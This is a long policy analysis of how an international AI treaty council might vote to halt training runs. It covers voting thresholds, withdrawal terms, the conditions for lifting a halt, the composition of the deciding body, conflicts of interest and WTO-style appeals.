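Survey evidence suggests that requiring consensus makes international organisations less effective. *Who performs better* (Panke, Polat and Hohlstein, 2022) used a survey to compare the perceived performance of 49 of them. According to Forethought's summary, respondents tended to rate organisations with consensus rules lower at solving problems, and those with more autonomous secretariats higher. The respondents worked at international organisations, so they knew the subject well, but their ratings are opinions rather than measured results. Governments may also insist on consensus where the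 problems are hardest, which could explain the lower ratings.

The voting rule also seems to matter less in a crisis than whether members agree. NATO decides by consensus, yet it invoked its mutual defence clause for the first time about a day after the attacks of 11 September 2001. In August 1990 the Security Council condemned Iraq's invasion of Kuwait on the day it happened and imposed sanctions four days later, although any of its five permanent members could have vetoed either step.

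In March 2011, NATO members disagreed about who should run the air campaign in Libya. Turkey, which wanted to restrain France, blocked the alliance's planning for a time. France, Britain and the United States had already started bombing, and NATO took full command about twelve days after they began. The need for consensus therefore delayed NATO but did not stop its most determined members from acting. In a dispute over halting AI training, the most determined member might be the one that wants to keep training.

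### When an outvoted state would obey

Maggi and Morelli (2003), in *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, ask when a government will obey a vote that it has lost, if nobody can force it to. In their model, members vote repeatedly on joint actions that work only if everyone takes part. An outvoted member can save itself the cost by defying the vote, but cooperation then ends for good. It obeys if

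c − b ≤ δ ÷ (1 − δ) × U

Here c is what the member loses by obeying, b is what it gains from the joint action, and U is its expected gain from each future decision. The discount factor δ is the weight it puts on the next decision relative to the present one. It is higher if the government is patient, expects to stay in office or votes often.

Suppose a council of five members votes repeatedly on halts. A halt that everyone obeys is worth 10 units to each member. A member that obeys loses 4 units if its own companies are barely affected and 16 if they have to stop training. In the first case it has a net gain of 6 and votes for the halt, and in the second it has a net loss of 6 and votes against. Before each decision, every member is equally likely to be in either position.

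A simple majority is the best rule because the council as a whole gains 6 units from a halt that three members support and loses 6 from one that only two support. Under this rule, each member gains an average of 1.125 units per decision, compared with about 0.19 under unanimity. The table shows whether an outvoted member would obey in an ordinary case and in a rare one where it would lose 40 units by stopping.

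| Weight on the next decision (δ) | Value of future cooperation | Ordinary halt (obeying loses 6) | Very costly halt (obeying loses 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 4.5 | Defies | Defies |
| 0.90 | 10.1 | Obeys | Defies |
| 0.97 | 36.4 | Obeys | Obeys |

The majority rule works for ordinary halts if δ, the weight governments give to the next vote relative to the current one, is at least 0.84. If governments value a benefit a year away at 90% of the same benefit today, the council would have to vote at least once every year and a half or so. For the very costly halt, it would have to vote about every four months. A treaty that went unused for years before a single vote would therefore give the losing state little reason to comply. Giving the council regular decisions to make, such as approving training runs, might make its rare halts easier to enforce.

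In this model, raising the threshold from three votes to four makes defiance more likely. An outvoted member still loses 6, but the expected gain from each future decision falls to 0.75 because the council misses some worthwhile halts. The required δ therefore rises to 0.89. Maggi and Morelli find that the best self-enforcing rule is always either the ideal majority or unanimity, which weakens the case for a qualified majority as a compromise between them. In practice, though, a larger majority may also be able to threaten heavier penalties.

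Unanimity works at any δ, the weight governments give to the future, because no member has to act against its own wishes. The model also implies that an organisation may do best with unanimity for high-stakes issues and majority voting for technical ones, as in the EU. Payments from winners to losers make majority rule easier to sustain, but not if governments care too little about the future.

Several of the model's assumptions fit a halt treaty poorly. For example, it assumes that members do not know in advance which side of future disputes they will be on, but the United States and China know that most halts would affect their own companies. Maggi and Morelli did not analyse such lasting differences between members, but their initial intuition is that the best rule would sometimes give vetoes only to the more powerful ones. This tentative suggestion is the best theoretical support for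 the claim that powerful states need a veto.

The punishment for one government's defiance, which is to abandon all future halts, is also less believable for AI because it would endanger the governments imposing it too. Maggi and Morelli suggest expelling the offender instead, but a country expelled for hosting a dangerous training run would be free to continue the run.

### Leaving the treaty

A government that cannot block a decision can still leave the organisation. Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found that organisations created between 1945 and 2014 were more likely to have an exit clause if they used majority or weighted voting than if they required unanimity. They interpret the clause as insurance that persuades weak states to join despite the risk of being outvoted. Powerful states could use the same clause, and their departure would do much more damage than a weak state's.

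A veto does not stop a state from leaving a treaty, because it lets the state block new obligations but not end existing ones it has come to dislike. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty had only two parties, the United States and the Soviet Union, so neither could be outvoted. The United States still left in 2002 because it wanted to build missile defences that the treaty banned. It has also withdrawn twice from the Paris Agreement on climate change, whose members decide by consensus. Under a treaty like MIRI's, which restricts training from the start, a US president who wanted to lift the restrictions could not do so with a veto and might withdraw instead.

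Finke surveyed the exit terms of earlier treaties, some of which appear below.

| Treaty | Notice required | Who has used the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Two years | Japan |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Three months | Nobody |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement (2015) | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |

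The length of the notice required for withdrawal does not obviously explain which states stayed in a treaty. A state can also avoid giving notice by breaking the treaty or suspending it. In 2023, Russia suspended its participation in New START, a nuclear arms treaty with the United States, instead of withdrawing, and accused the United States of breaking the treaty.

Under MIRI's draft treaty, a member could withdraw with 12 months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests, a standard phrase in arms control. The Council would have no vote on that decision. During the 12 months, the member would have to remove its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment from its territory, or permanently disable them. Scher and colleagues say these duties go beyond anything they readily found in earlier treaties. If the country tried to build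 superintelligence after leaving, the other members could still use force against it.

Finke recommends four months' notice to withdraw, based on a different scenario, in which a country outside the treaty obtains enough chips to train at the treaty's limit and starts building a data centre. The fastest anyone has built a frontier data centre so far is about four months, so a member that had to wait longer to leave might fall behind. With 12 months' notice, it could remain bound for eight months after its rival was ready. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of 86 agreements in an earlier study. Without such a rival, Finke would not include a withdrawal clause.

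The two periods differ because they protect different countries. MIRI's gives the remaining members time to ensure that the departing state cannot train dangerous models, while Finke's lets the departing state respond to an outsider. MIRI's terms would be safer if a state followed them, but a government that left in order to train AI would be unlikely to destroy its chips first. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea after it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. One remedy they mention is moving important AI infrastructure to third countries, which could confiscate it if its owner withdrew. The United States and China would probably resist this even more than the notice period.

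Either period is also long compared with the 19-day training run in the earlier examples. Notice therefore gives protection only if the departing state keeps obeying halts until it leaves. Drafters should state that a halt already in force binds the state throughout the notice period, and that giving notice does not suspend inspections.

### The vote that ends a halt

A government is more likely to accept a halt if it can see how the halt might end. None of the treaties that Finke surveyed defines a success condition that would end the whole treaty. They mostly cover what happens if a member wants to leave early. Finke therefore graded several possible conditions for relaxing a limit on AI training by their accuracy (how well they capture whether the risks have been dealt with) and their verifiability (how easily members can tell that they have been met).

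| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Protection of sovereignty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed date arrives | Low | High | Medium |
| No serious AI incidents occur | Medium | High | Medium |
| A global AI project exists | Medium | High | Low |
| Safety research and society are sufficiently prepared | High | Medium | Medium |

Finke considers accuracy the most important, followed by sovereignty, and so favours preparedness, but the right test for it is hard to write. Members could list research problems that must be solved first, or require a model to withstand determined attackers. Finke describes a trial of the second kind, in which testers spent about 3,000 hours trying to make a protected AI system produce harmful answers. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded on all ten within five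 days. A council that had accepted the private trial's result would have lifted its limit too early.

Because of this difficulty, Finke would postpone the choice. Limits would apply for five years while a new organisation worked out the conditions for relaxing them. These conditions would cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would then have to agree to them. If they failed to agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. Finke prefers this to leaving the decision to the organisation alone, which might set conditions that were too lax or too strict.

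The proposal does not say what happens if members cannot agree on the extension either. The agreement would presumably expire, so one member that wanted to resume training could end it by refusing every proposal. Finke suggests that the consent of only some members might be enough, which would reduce this danger if those members did not include every country with a leading developer.

MIRI's draft has no end date, and the United States and China would both have to agree before its main limits were relaxed. Scher and colleagues suggest that the conditions for relaxing them might include several years of success in alignment, which means getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. They also mention controls on misuse and a cautious, internationally monitored AI project. A conference of all members would review the agreement every three years but could not change it.

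The default matters just as much for a halt to a single training run. On a council of twelve with a two-thirds rule, any five members can end a halt that expires unless renewed. A halt that lasts until the council lifts it takes eight votes to end, so any five members can prolong it. An American government that wanted to restart a run would therefore need four allies under the renewal rule and seven under the lifting rule. This would make it more willing to join a treaty with a renewal rule, and less tempted to leave after losing a vote, as Japan eventually left the International Whaling Commission.

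Frequent renewal votes would make a long halt more likely to lapse. If each vote had an independent 90% chance of passing, a halt that expired every 14 days would need 25 renewals to last a year and would have about a 7% chance of getting them all. If three-month extensions followed the first 14 days, the halt would need four renewals and would have about a 66% chance. Longer extensions are reasonable once inspectors have had time to confirm the danger. When the council first extends a halt, it could also specify which test results would justify lifting it, so that the developer knows what to fix.

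A statement that the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025 sets a stricter test for lifting a ban on superintelligence. Its signatories, who include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, call for a ban on developing it until there is "broad scientific consensus" that this will be done safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions must be met, either scientists or the public could in effect keep the ban in place.

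The statement does not define a consensus or say whose public has to agree. Scientists were far from a consensus on safety in a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite. Of the respondents from leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Finke proposes surveying experts in the United States and China about the risks and the most promising remedies, but expects contradictory answers at first. Public opinion would be harder to use, since most countries have little data on support for limiting AI. A treaty could instead require approval by national parliaments, though this would give each country's politicians another veto.

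### American and Chinese views on binding control

Neither the United States nor China is known to have publicly accepted an international body that could order it to stop AI training. The United States declined to sign even a non-binding declaration, which China signed, at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". He rejected global governance of AI again at the New Delhi AI summit in February 2026.

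The American position leaves some room for agreements on narrower subjects. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would develop an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention. He was proposing to enforce limits on biological weapons, not on AI, but he evidently did not object to international verification in principle.

China has been much more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government published an action plan that supported a central role for the UN. But the plan emphasised national sovereignty and focused mainly on development, shared standards and access to technology. It did not propose a binding limit on training, so China's support for global governance is not evidence that it would obey a vote to halt a Chinese model.

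A veto would address part of the American objection by letting the United States refuse any order it disliked, but it would not address an objection to having such a body at all. Kratsios's statements do not distinguish between objecting to unwanted orders and objecting to the body itself, so a negotiator would need to find out which matters more in Washington.

Fear of the technology could change both governments' positions more than any voting rule. Finke notes that President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of the Cuban missile crisis leading to nuclear war at one in three or higher, and argues that such beliefs led states to accept inspections they would otherwise have considered too intrusive. This is plausible, but the Non-Proliferation Treaty required those inspections only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did not allow regular on-site inspections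 of their own nuclear forces until the late 1980s, about 25 years after the crisis.

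## Which states and experts sit on the deciding body

Governments may decide whether to obey a halt based on who ordered it as well as how many members voted for it. Drafters could give the seats to the states that host frontier developers, a larger group elected by all members, the national AI safety institutes, or experts who do not represent a government. They could also combine these options, for example by letting one official decide after hearing from experts.

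The best argument for giving the host states seats on the body is that only they can stop a model quickly. In June 2026 a US Department of Commerce export-control directive forced Anthropic to disable two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, worldwide. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues note in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the suspension lasted 18 days. The directive covered finished models rather than training, but no international body could have acted so directly. Tucker and colleagues object that officials imposed and lifted the suspension at their own discretion, without a statutory process.

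Consensus suits a council of states that host AI developers, as it suits MIRI's two-member council, because each member would have to carry out the decision at home. But every member would also have companies to protect, and countries that share the danger but host no developer would have no say.

### Reserved and elected seats at the IAEA

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) gives seats on its 35-member Board of Governors to both technically advanced states and elected ones. Each member has one vote. Under Article VI of the IAEA's statute, the outgoing Board designates the ten members most advanced in nuclear technology, including the production of raw materials such as uranium. If any of eight regions has no state among those ten, the Board also designates the most advanced member from that region. The Board designated 13 members for 2024–25, according to the IAEA's *Election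 of Members of the Board of Governors* (2024).

The General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, elects the other 22 Board members for two-year terms. Twenty of these seats go to specific regions, and the other two go to wider groups of regions. An elected member cannot hold the same kind of seat for two terms in a row, but the Board can designate the same advanced states every year. The budget needs two thirds of the votes, while most other decisions need only a majority of those present and voting, so abstentions don't count.

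Governments argued hard over this mixture in 1956, as Mayhew recounts in *A Long and Tiresome Journey* (2026). Belgium, then one of the main producers of nuclear raw materials, said the agency could not exist without the producers. India replied that letting a few industrial countries dominate the Board would create "a colonial situation". Egypt wanted any country that claimed superiority in atomic energy to prove it.

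All three arguments would come up again over AI. Belgium's argument would support a seat for the Netherlands, which makes chipmaking machines. Egypt's is harder to satisfy, because Article VI doesn't say how to measure how advanced a country is and leaves that judgment to the sitting Board. An AI treaty could use a published measure, such as the computation used to train each country's largest models, but governments might then encourage large training runs to keep a seat.

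The IAEA's formula does not name the advanced states, which is a strength because the Board can replace one without amending the statute. Changing the number of seats requires an amendment, which is much slower. One adopted in 1984 to make room for China took six years to enter into force, and one adopted in 1999 to change the elected seats had still not done so by September 2026.

The Board's vote on Iran on 12 June 2025 shows how the two kinds of member can combine. The United States, Britain, France and Germany drafted a resolution finding that Iran had not complied with its safeguards obligations, which let inspectors check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use (AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025)). The Board adopted it by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions. Paraguay and Venezuela could not vote. The table groups the votes listed in *Armenia abstains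 from IAEA Board of Governors resolution vote condemning Iran* (2025) by type of seat and region.

| Group | For | Against | Abstained | Could not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designated members (13) | 8 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Elected, Western Europe (4) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Elected, Eastern Europe (3) | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Elected, Latin America (5) | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Elected, Africa (5) | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
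| Elected, Asia and the Pacific (5) | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

China and Russia voted against the resolution but could not block it, because a designated seat carries no veto. The advanced states were divided, with Brazil, India and South Africa abstaining. Of the ten elected members from Africa, Asia and the Pacific, only Morocco and South Korea voted in favor. A halt that passed with similar support would be valid, but a government that wanted to ignore it could easily call it a Western decision.

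The result also depended on how the rule treats abstentions. The 19 votes were 86% of those cast but only 54% of the Board. If the resolution had needed two thirds of all 35 members, it would have fallen five votes short. If it had needed a majority of all designated members and a majority of all elected members, it would have failed by one vote, because only 11 of the 22 elected members voted for it.

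In September 2026 the Board went further and reported Iran to the Security Council, by 23 votes to 3 with eight abstentions. One member could not vote because it had not paid its dues, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Russia and China again voted against. States probably accept a simple majority on the Board more easily because only the Security Council can impose sanctions. A council that could order a halt would be more threatening, so its members would probably insist on a qualified or double majority.

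### The institutes as voters

The case for the national institutes is that they can test a model themselves, while most diplomats would have to rely on someone else's summary. A fairly low threshold, such as the four out of nine in the earlier example, suits votes based on tests because a few positive findings can be strong evidence of danger. Recording each institute's findings separately helps keep their errors independent and would also make it harder for a government to press its institute to follow an ally.

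The treaty that Scholefield and colleagues propose would rely on a network of institutes, and such a network already exists. Governments set it up in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025, when Britain took over as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. UK AISI lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

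The network runs joint tests but has no power to stop a training run or demand access to a model. Turning it into a deciding body would require a new treaty and probably new members. China and India are not members, and most of the ten members are American allies. If each member had one vote, France would be represented twice, by its own institute and through the EU.

Beijing would be unlikely to obey this group, and Washington might not want China to join it. NIST, the agency that houses the American institute, mentions reflecting American values and countering "authoritarian influence" in its account of the institute's international work. Adding one Chinese institute would not solve the problem, because it would have only one of eleven votes. China might accept a rule that requires a positive finding from at least one institute in each of two groups before a halt, if it helped choose one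 of the groups. That rule would also let the group China helped choose block halts, so it would work only if that group's institutes were willing to report dangers in Chinese models.

The institutes are independent of the companies but not of their governments, which fund them and can replace their leaders. The White House's short-lived request to keep new models from British testers showed how easily a government can interfere. A treaty could guarantee each institute's budget for several years and give its director a fixed term. It could also require each institute to publish its verdict, so that a minister could only overrule it openly.

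### The UN's forty experts

Independent experts don't take instructions from governments, so they should find it easier to report unwelcome evidence. They may also mind being outvoted less than diplomats do. Forethought notes that this was part of the reason the international technical unions of the nineteenth century, whose members tended to be technical experts, adopted majority voting. But those unions had narrow powers, and an expert vote on halting a country's most valuable industry would attract far more political pressure.

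The UN already has an expert body on AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve for three years in a personal capacity. The General Assembly's resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), allows no more than two members with the same nationality or affiliation and excludes UN employees. Candidates must disclose financial, professional and personal interests that could affect their impartiality, and members must keep their disclosures up to date.

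More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries answered an open call that autumn, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. The secretary-general recommended 40 of them as a single list, considering expertise, geography and gender. Such appointments often pass without a vote, but the United States asked for one. On 12 February 2026 the Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against it, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained.

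The American representative called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. Ukraine's representative said that the expert nominated by Russia helped to manage a leading state-owned bank and might have a conflict of interest. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject that expert without opposing the other 39.

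Under the nationality limit, Americans and Chinese together can hold at most four of the 40 seats. This makes sense for a body that reviews research for every country. But if the body could order halts, the two countries with the most at stake would have at most a tenth of the votes, and the experts casting those votes would not represent them.

The panel was designed to review existing research, not to issue orders. It covers only civilian AI, and its annual report must not prescribe policy. It released a preliminary report in July 2026 and plans its first full report for 2027 (United Nations, 2026). A halt, by contrast, would need new tests of one particular model within days. Tucker and colleagues also criticise the preliminary report for presenting a broad consensus and saying of disagreement only that "no member endorses every point". A council deciding on a halt would need to know how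 many experts disagreed, and why.

Oweke's *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes a dispute over how far to separate the experts from governments. Developing countries wanted more say over nominations and some guidance of the panel's work, while richer countries firmly opposed any channel for government influence. The climate panel, the IPCC, involves governments much more closely by having them approve its summaries for policymakers. This gives governments a stake in the findings, but its assessments take six to seven years. Expert panels are therefore suited to deciding factual questions by majority vote, such as whether a model can evade its developers' control, while governments or an official decide how to respond.

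### One official after expert advice

Under the International Health Regulations, the director-general of the World Health Organization (WHO) makes the final decision on whether an outbreak is a "public health emergency of international concern". The director-general consults the country where the outbreak is happening and, if the two do not agree within 48 hours, calls an emergency committee of experts for advice. The country can present its case to the committee but cannot veto the decision.

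The committee's advice is not binding, as the mpox outbreak of 2022 showed. When the committee first met in June, most members opposed declaring an emergency, and the director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, followed their advice. By the time they met again on 21 July, the disease was spreading in many countries that had rarely seen it, but the members still could not agree. Tedros told reporters nine had opposed a declaration and six had supported it. On 23 July he declared an emergency anyway, the first time a director-general had done so without the committee's support.

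Under a simple majority rule, the WHO would have waited. In effect, Tedros acted on the support of 40% of the experts, close to the four-out-of-nine threshold in the earlier example. Cases fell from August, and he ended the emergency in May 2023. Vaccination and changes in behaviour might have reduced the spread without a declaration, so the fall in cases does not prove that he was right to declare the emergency.

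Letting one official decide does not guarantee speed either. In January 2020 the committee on the new coronavirus was divided over two days of meetings, and Tedros waited another week before declaring an emergency. He could have overruled the doubters, as he did in 2022. An official who depends on governments for information, money and reappointment may hesitate to act when one of them strongly wants a delay.

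WHO members amended the regulations in June 2024, and the changes took effect for most countries in September 2025. The amendments added a higher level of alarm, the "pandemic emergency", for a communicable disease that is spreading widely or at high risk of doing so, threatens to overwhelm health systems and cause serious disruption, and requires a much stronger international response. The director-general also decides, after advice from the committee, whether an outbreak has reached this level. Under the amendments, the director-general must also send member states the evidence behind any temporary recommendations, along with the committee's composition and views.

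After the mpox dispute, governments left the decision with one person but asked for more openness about the advice. They probably tolerate giving one person so much discretion because a declaration leads only to recommendations, which countries may ignore. Even so, the United States rejected the amendments in July 2025, citing its sovereignty, and left the WHO in January 2026.

For AI, a single official would be better suited to ordering a short first halt than a long one. After consulting experts, the head of the technical body could start the 14-day halt described earlier, which lapses unless a council votes to extend it. The official would have to publish the experts' views, so the council would know before voting whether most of them had supported the halt.

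### Whether a state should vote on its own developers

A government that votes on its own company's model is in some ways a judge in its own case. Accuser and accused can't vote on chemical weapons inspections, but Article VI of the IAEA's statute has no similar rule. In September 2026 the United States helped draft the resolution against Iran while the two countries were at war, and Iran's ambassador called the resolution a "political tool". Excluding the United States from the vote would not have changed the outcome, but it would have made that accusation slightly harder to sustain.

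Excluding the host also has drawbacks. The host's institute may know the model best, and its government has to carry out the halt. Its rivals, who may gain from the delay, would keep their votes. The table shows what happens on the earlier twelve-member council if various members withdraw from a vote on an American training run. It assumes equal votes and counts only the members still entitled to vote.

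| Members who withdraw | Members left | Votes for a simple majority | Votes for two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 7 | 8 |
| United States | 11 | 6 | 8 |
| United States and China | 10 | 6 | 7 |
| United States, China, Britain and France | 8 | 5 | 6 |
| Those four, Japan, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates | 5 | 3 | 4 |

If a twelve-member body decides by a two-thirds vote, excluding the United States makes no difference when it would have voted against the halt, because a halt needs eight of the other eleven votes either way. Under consensus, excluding it removes its veto. Recusal, the withdrawal of a member with a conflict of interest, therefore matters most under the rules that powerful states prefer, and they would resist it most strongly under those rules.

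The last row shows that a broad definition of conflict can exclude most of a council. Japan's SoftBank is a major investor in OpenAI, South Korean companies make much of the memory for AI chips, and the Emirates have large data centres and have invested state-backed money in American developers. If these three countries withdrew along with the four hosts, Brazil, Canada, Germany, India and Nigeria would decide alone. Four of them could stop the run, though possibly none of them would have tested the model.

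Five members might be too few to hold a vote. The IAEA's Board needs two thirds of its members present for a quorum, which on the 12-member AI council would be eight. If only the four hosts withdrew, exactly eight would remain, and a government friendly to the developer could block the vote by staying away. Drafters could prevent this by counting withdrawn members toward the quorum.

Under the courts' "rule of necessity", a judge with a conflict of interest may hear a case if every available judge has the same conflict. In 1980 the US Supreme Court used this rule to decide a case about the pay of federal judges, including its own members. An AI council could similarly keep members with indirect interests, such as investors and chip suppliers, and exclude only the host and the state that proposed the halt.

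If China proposed a halt to an American run, this rule would exclude both countries from the vote and require seven of the other ten votes. China could keep its vote by asking an ally to make the proposal, so a stricter version would always exclude the host's main rival. Under either version, the host should be able to present evidence and question the testers, much as a country with an outbreak can address the WHO's emergency committee.

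### Shares, past jobs and outside funding

Owning company shares is the clearest conflict of interest for experts, because a halt could wipe out much of a developer's value and voters would know about it before investors did. A treaty could bar voting experts from holding shares in any frontier developer or its main chip suppliers. Some researchers own shares in private companies that they cannot sell quickly, and they could not join until they had sold them.

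Former employees are a harder case, because many people who know how to train a frontier model learned it at one of a few companies. Excluding all of them would remove much of the expertise the body needs. A more reasonable rule would bar experts from cases involving a company that employed them in the past two or three years, or that company's close competitors. The rule should also cover future jobs, since an expert who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to please it.

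The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, proposes standards for outside organisations that test models inside AI companies. Under these standards, the companies should not own or govern the testing organisations, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. The signatories had voluntary arrangements in mind, but the same conditions would be a sensible minimum for contractors who test models for a treaty body.

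The UN panel's experience suggests that disclosure alone is not enough. Oweke found that four of its 40 experts worked mainly for big American technology companies. The limit of two experts per affiliation allows this because it applies to each company, not to the industry. Tucker and colleagues noted that the preliminary report named the panel's funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but gave no amounts or conditions and included no declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was not evidence that anyone had captured the panel.

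In September 2026 the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after an investigation into the AI panel's ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic (Ahmed, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, 2026). Grants can create such ties even for experts who have never worked for an AI developer, so experts should declare their institutions' funders as well as their own income.

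According to Tucker and colleagues, the European Medicines Agency puts its experts' declarations of interests in a searchable public database, the WHO discloses interests before meetings and reports, and the IPCC has a standing committee review confidential forms. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish full declarations and set up a conflict-of-interest committee with rules on recusal. A treaty body would need such a committee even more, and it should settle most conflicts before any case begins. Otherwise a government could use up much of a 19-day training run by challenging the experts one at a time.

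Strong opinions need different treatment, because excluding everyone with a known view would leave mostly people who had not thought much about the question. Yoshua Bengio, one of the panel's two chairs, signed the Future of Life Institute's call for a ban on superintelligence. A government opposed to halts might call him biased, but someone who had publicly dismissed the danger would be open to the same charge. It would be better to choose experts who disagree with each other and publish their reasons.

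A large roster would make all these rules easier to apply. If a treaty had 40 approved experts and a third of them had a conflict of interest in a case, 26 would remain, more than enough to choose a panel of nine at random. National institutes are harder to replace. If the American and British institutes had to withdraw from a case about an American model, the network might lose the two members best able to test it, so they should submit their test results even when they cannot vote.

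## Review panels and WTO-style dispute settlement

Even with an accurate council, many of the halted runs would be safe. In the earlier example of nine institutes, a four-vote rule halts only 0.8% of safe runs, but safe runs outnumber dangerous ones by 99 to 1, so about 45% of halts would be false. A treaty could correct some of these errors by letting someone challenge a halt after the vote.

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) have filed more than 640 complaints against one another since 1995. WTO panels are a loose comparison for an AI review panel, because they judge governments' trade measures rather than an international council's orders. But they have dealt with contested science, missed deadlines and losing governments that refuse to accept a ruling, and an AI review panel would face the same problems.

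### Grounds for challenging a halt

A challenger could claim that the deciding body got the facts wrong, broke its own procedure, or exceeded its powers. Each claim requires a different remedy.

| Claim | Example | Likely challenger | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The facts are wrong | Scoring software misread the model's answers | The developer | New tests, and an end to the halt if they find no danger |
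| The body broke its procedure | A member with a conflict of interest voted | The host state | A new vote within days |
| The body exceeded its powers | It halted a run below the treaty's compute threshold | The host or any other member | Cancellation of the order |

A procedural mistake does not make a model safe, so the halt should continue while the council votes again. Cancelling an order because the council exceeded its powers is harder to accept, since the model might still be dangerous. But states would have agreed to obey only certain kinds of order, and they would be reluctant to join if the council could extend its own powers in an emergency.

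Another state might also want to challenge a decision not to halt training, or to lift a halt early. Drafters tend to think of appeals as protection for developers, so they may provide for review only of decisions to halt. Mistaken halts would then be corrected, but failures to halt when necessary would not.

At the WTO only governments can bring cases, so a company must persuade its own government to act for it. A similar rule for AI would prevent a rich developer from filing repeated objections, but it would also let a government drop a good case in exchange for a diplomatic favour. A reasonable compromise would let the developer challenge the facts, since it knows its model best, and leave the other two claims to states.

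### Arguments for and against review

Review could correct errors and also make a halt more legitimate. A government that has lost a vote may find it easier to explain compliance at home if independent evaluators have confirmed the danger. Governments may also be more willing to join if they know a hostile majority could not invent evidence.

The main arguments against review are delay, leaks and pressure on the reviewers. A second team of testers means more people who could copy a model or learn how a company trains it. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information among the drawbacks of verifying their agreement, even without reviewers. A government can also lobby or threaten three reviewers more easily than a council of twelve states.

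Under the WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes*, panels meet in closed session, cannot reveal confidential information without permission, and do not attribute opinions to individual panellists. These rules are probably enough to protect sales figures. A copied AI model would be worth much more, and confidentiality rules could not undo the copying.

### If training continues during the appeal

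Drafters should decide whether an appeal suspends the halt before they choose who hears it. Suppose the technical body orders the 19-day run described earlier to stop on day 12, with seven days of training left, and the developer's government appeals at once. The table compares a ten-day technical panel with two versions of the WTO timetable, assuming that the developer wins and that its 1,000 idle chips cost $2 an hour each.

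| Reviewer | Day of ruling | If the appeal suspends the halt | If the halt stays in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical panel, ten days | 22 | Training ended 3 days before the ruling | Training ends on day 29; idle chips cost $0.5 million |
| WTO panel, urgent timetable | 122 | Training ended 103 days before the ruling | Training ends on day 129; idle chips cost $5.3 million |
| WTO panel and appeal, normal timetable | 437 | Training ended 418 days before the ruling | Training ends on day 444; idle chips cost $20 million |

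Even the fastest of these panels rules too late if an appeal suspends the halt, and a developer would appeal every halt, even without a case. If the halt stays in force during the appeal, the choice of panel affects only how much a false halt costs. For 100,000 chips that cost would be a hundred times higher, so a slow panel could still be ruinous.

Suspending a halt order during review would be less harmful for a training run with several months left, because a ten-day panel could rule well before the run ended. But a developer could shorten the remaining time by adding chips, and a model might be dangerous before training is complete.

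The same difficulty arises when the council lifts a halt and another state objects. Letting training resume could make the objection pointless, while keeping the halt in force would let any member prolong it by objecting. A treaty could allow one objection and keep the halt in place for up to ten days while the panel considers it.

### How a WTO case proceeds

A WTO case begins with consultations between the two governments. The accused government has ten days to reply, while MIRI's draft allows five days for an explanation. If talks fail, the complainant can ask for a panel, normally of three people who are not citizens of either side. The losing side can appeal on points of law but not on the facts.

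| Stage | Legal deadline | Whether one government can block it |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days, or 20 if urgent | No, because the complainant can then request a panel |
| Creation of the panel | The second meeting that considers the request | Only at the first meeting |
| Panel's work | Normally six months, or three if urgent | No |
| Adoption of the report | 60 days after circulation | Only by appealing |
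| Appeal | Normally 60 days, at most 90 | Yes, in practice, since December 2019 |
| Compliance | Normally no more than 15 months | The loser can refuse, at the risk of retaliation |
| Authorised retaliation | 30 days after the compliance period | No, though a dispute over the amount goes to arbitration |

A panel report becomes binding when the WTO's members adopt it. Adoption is automatic unless every member present agrees to reject the report, a rule known as reverse consensus. Rejection would need the agreement of the party that won the case, so adoption is practically certain. Before 1995, adoption required ordinary consensus, so the losing party could block it.

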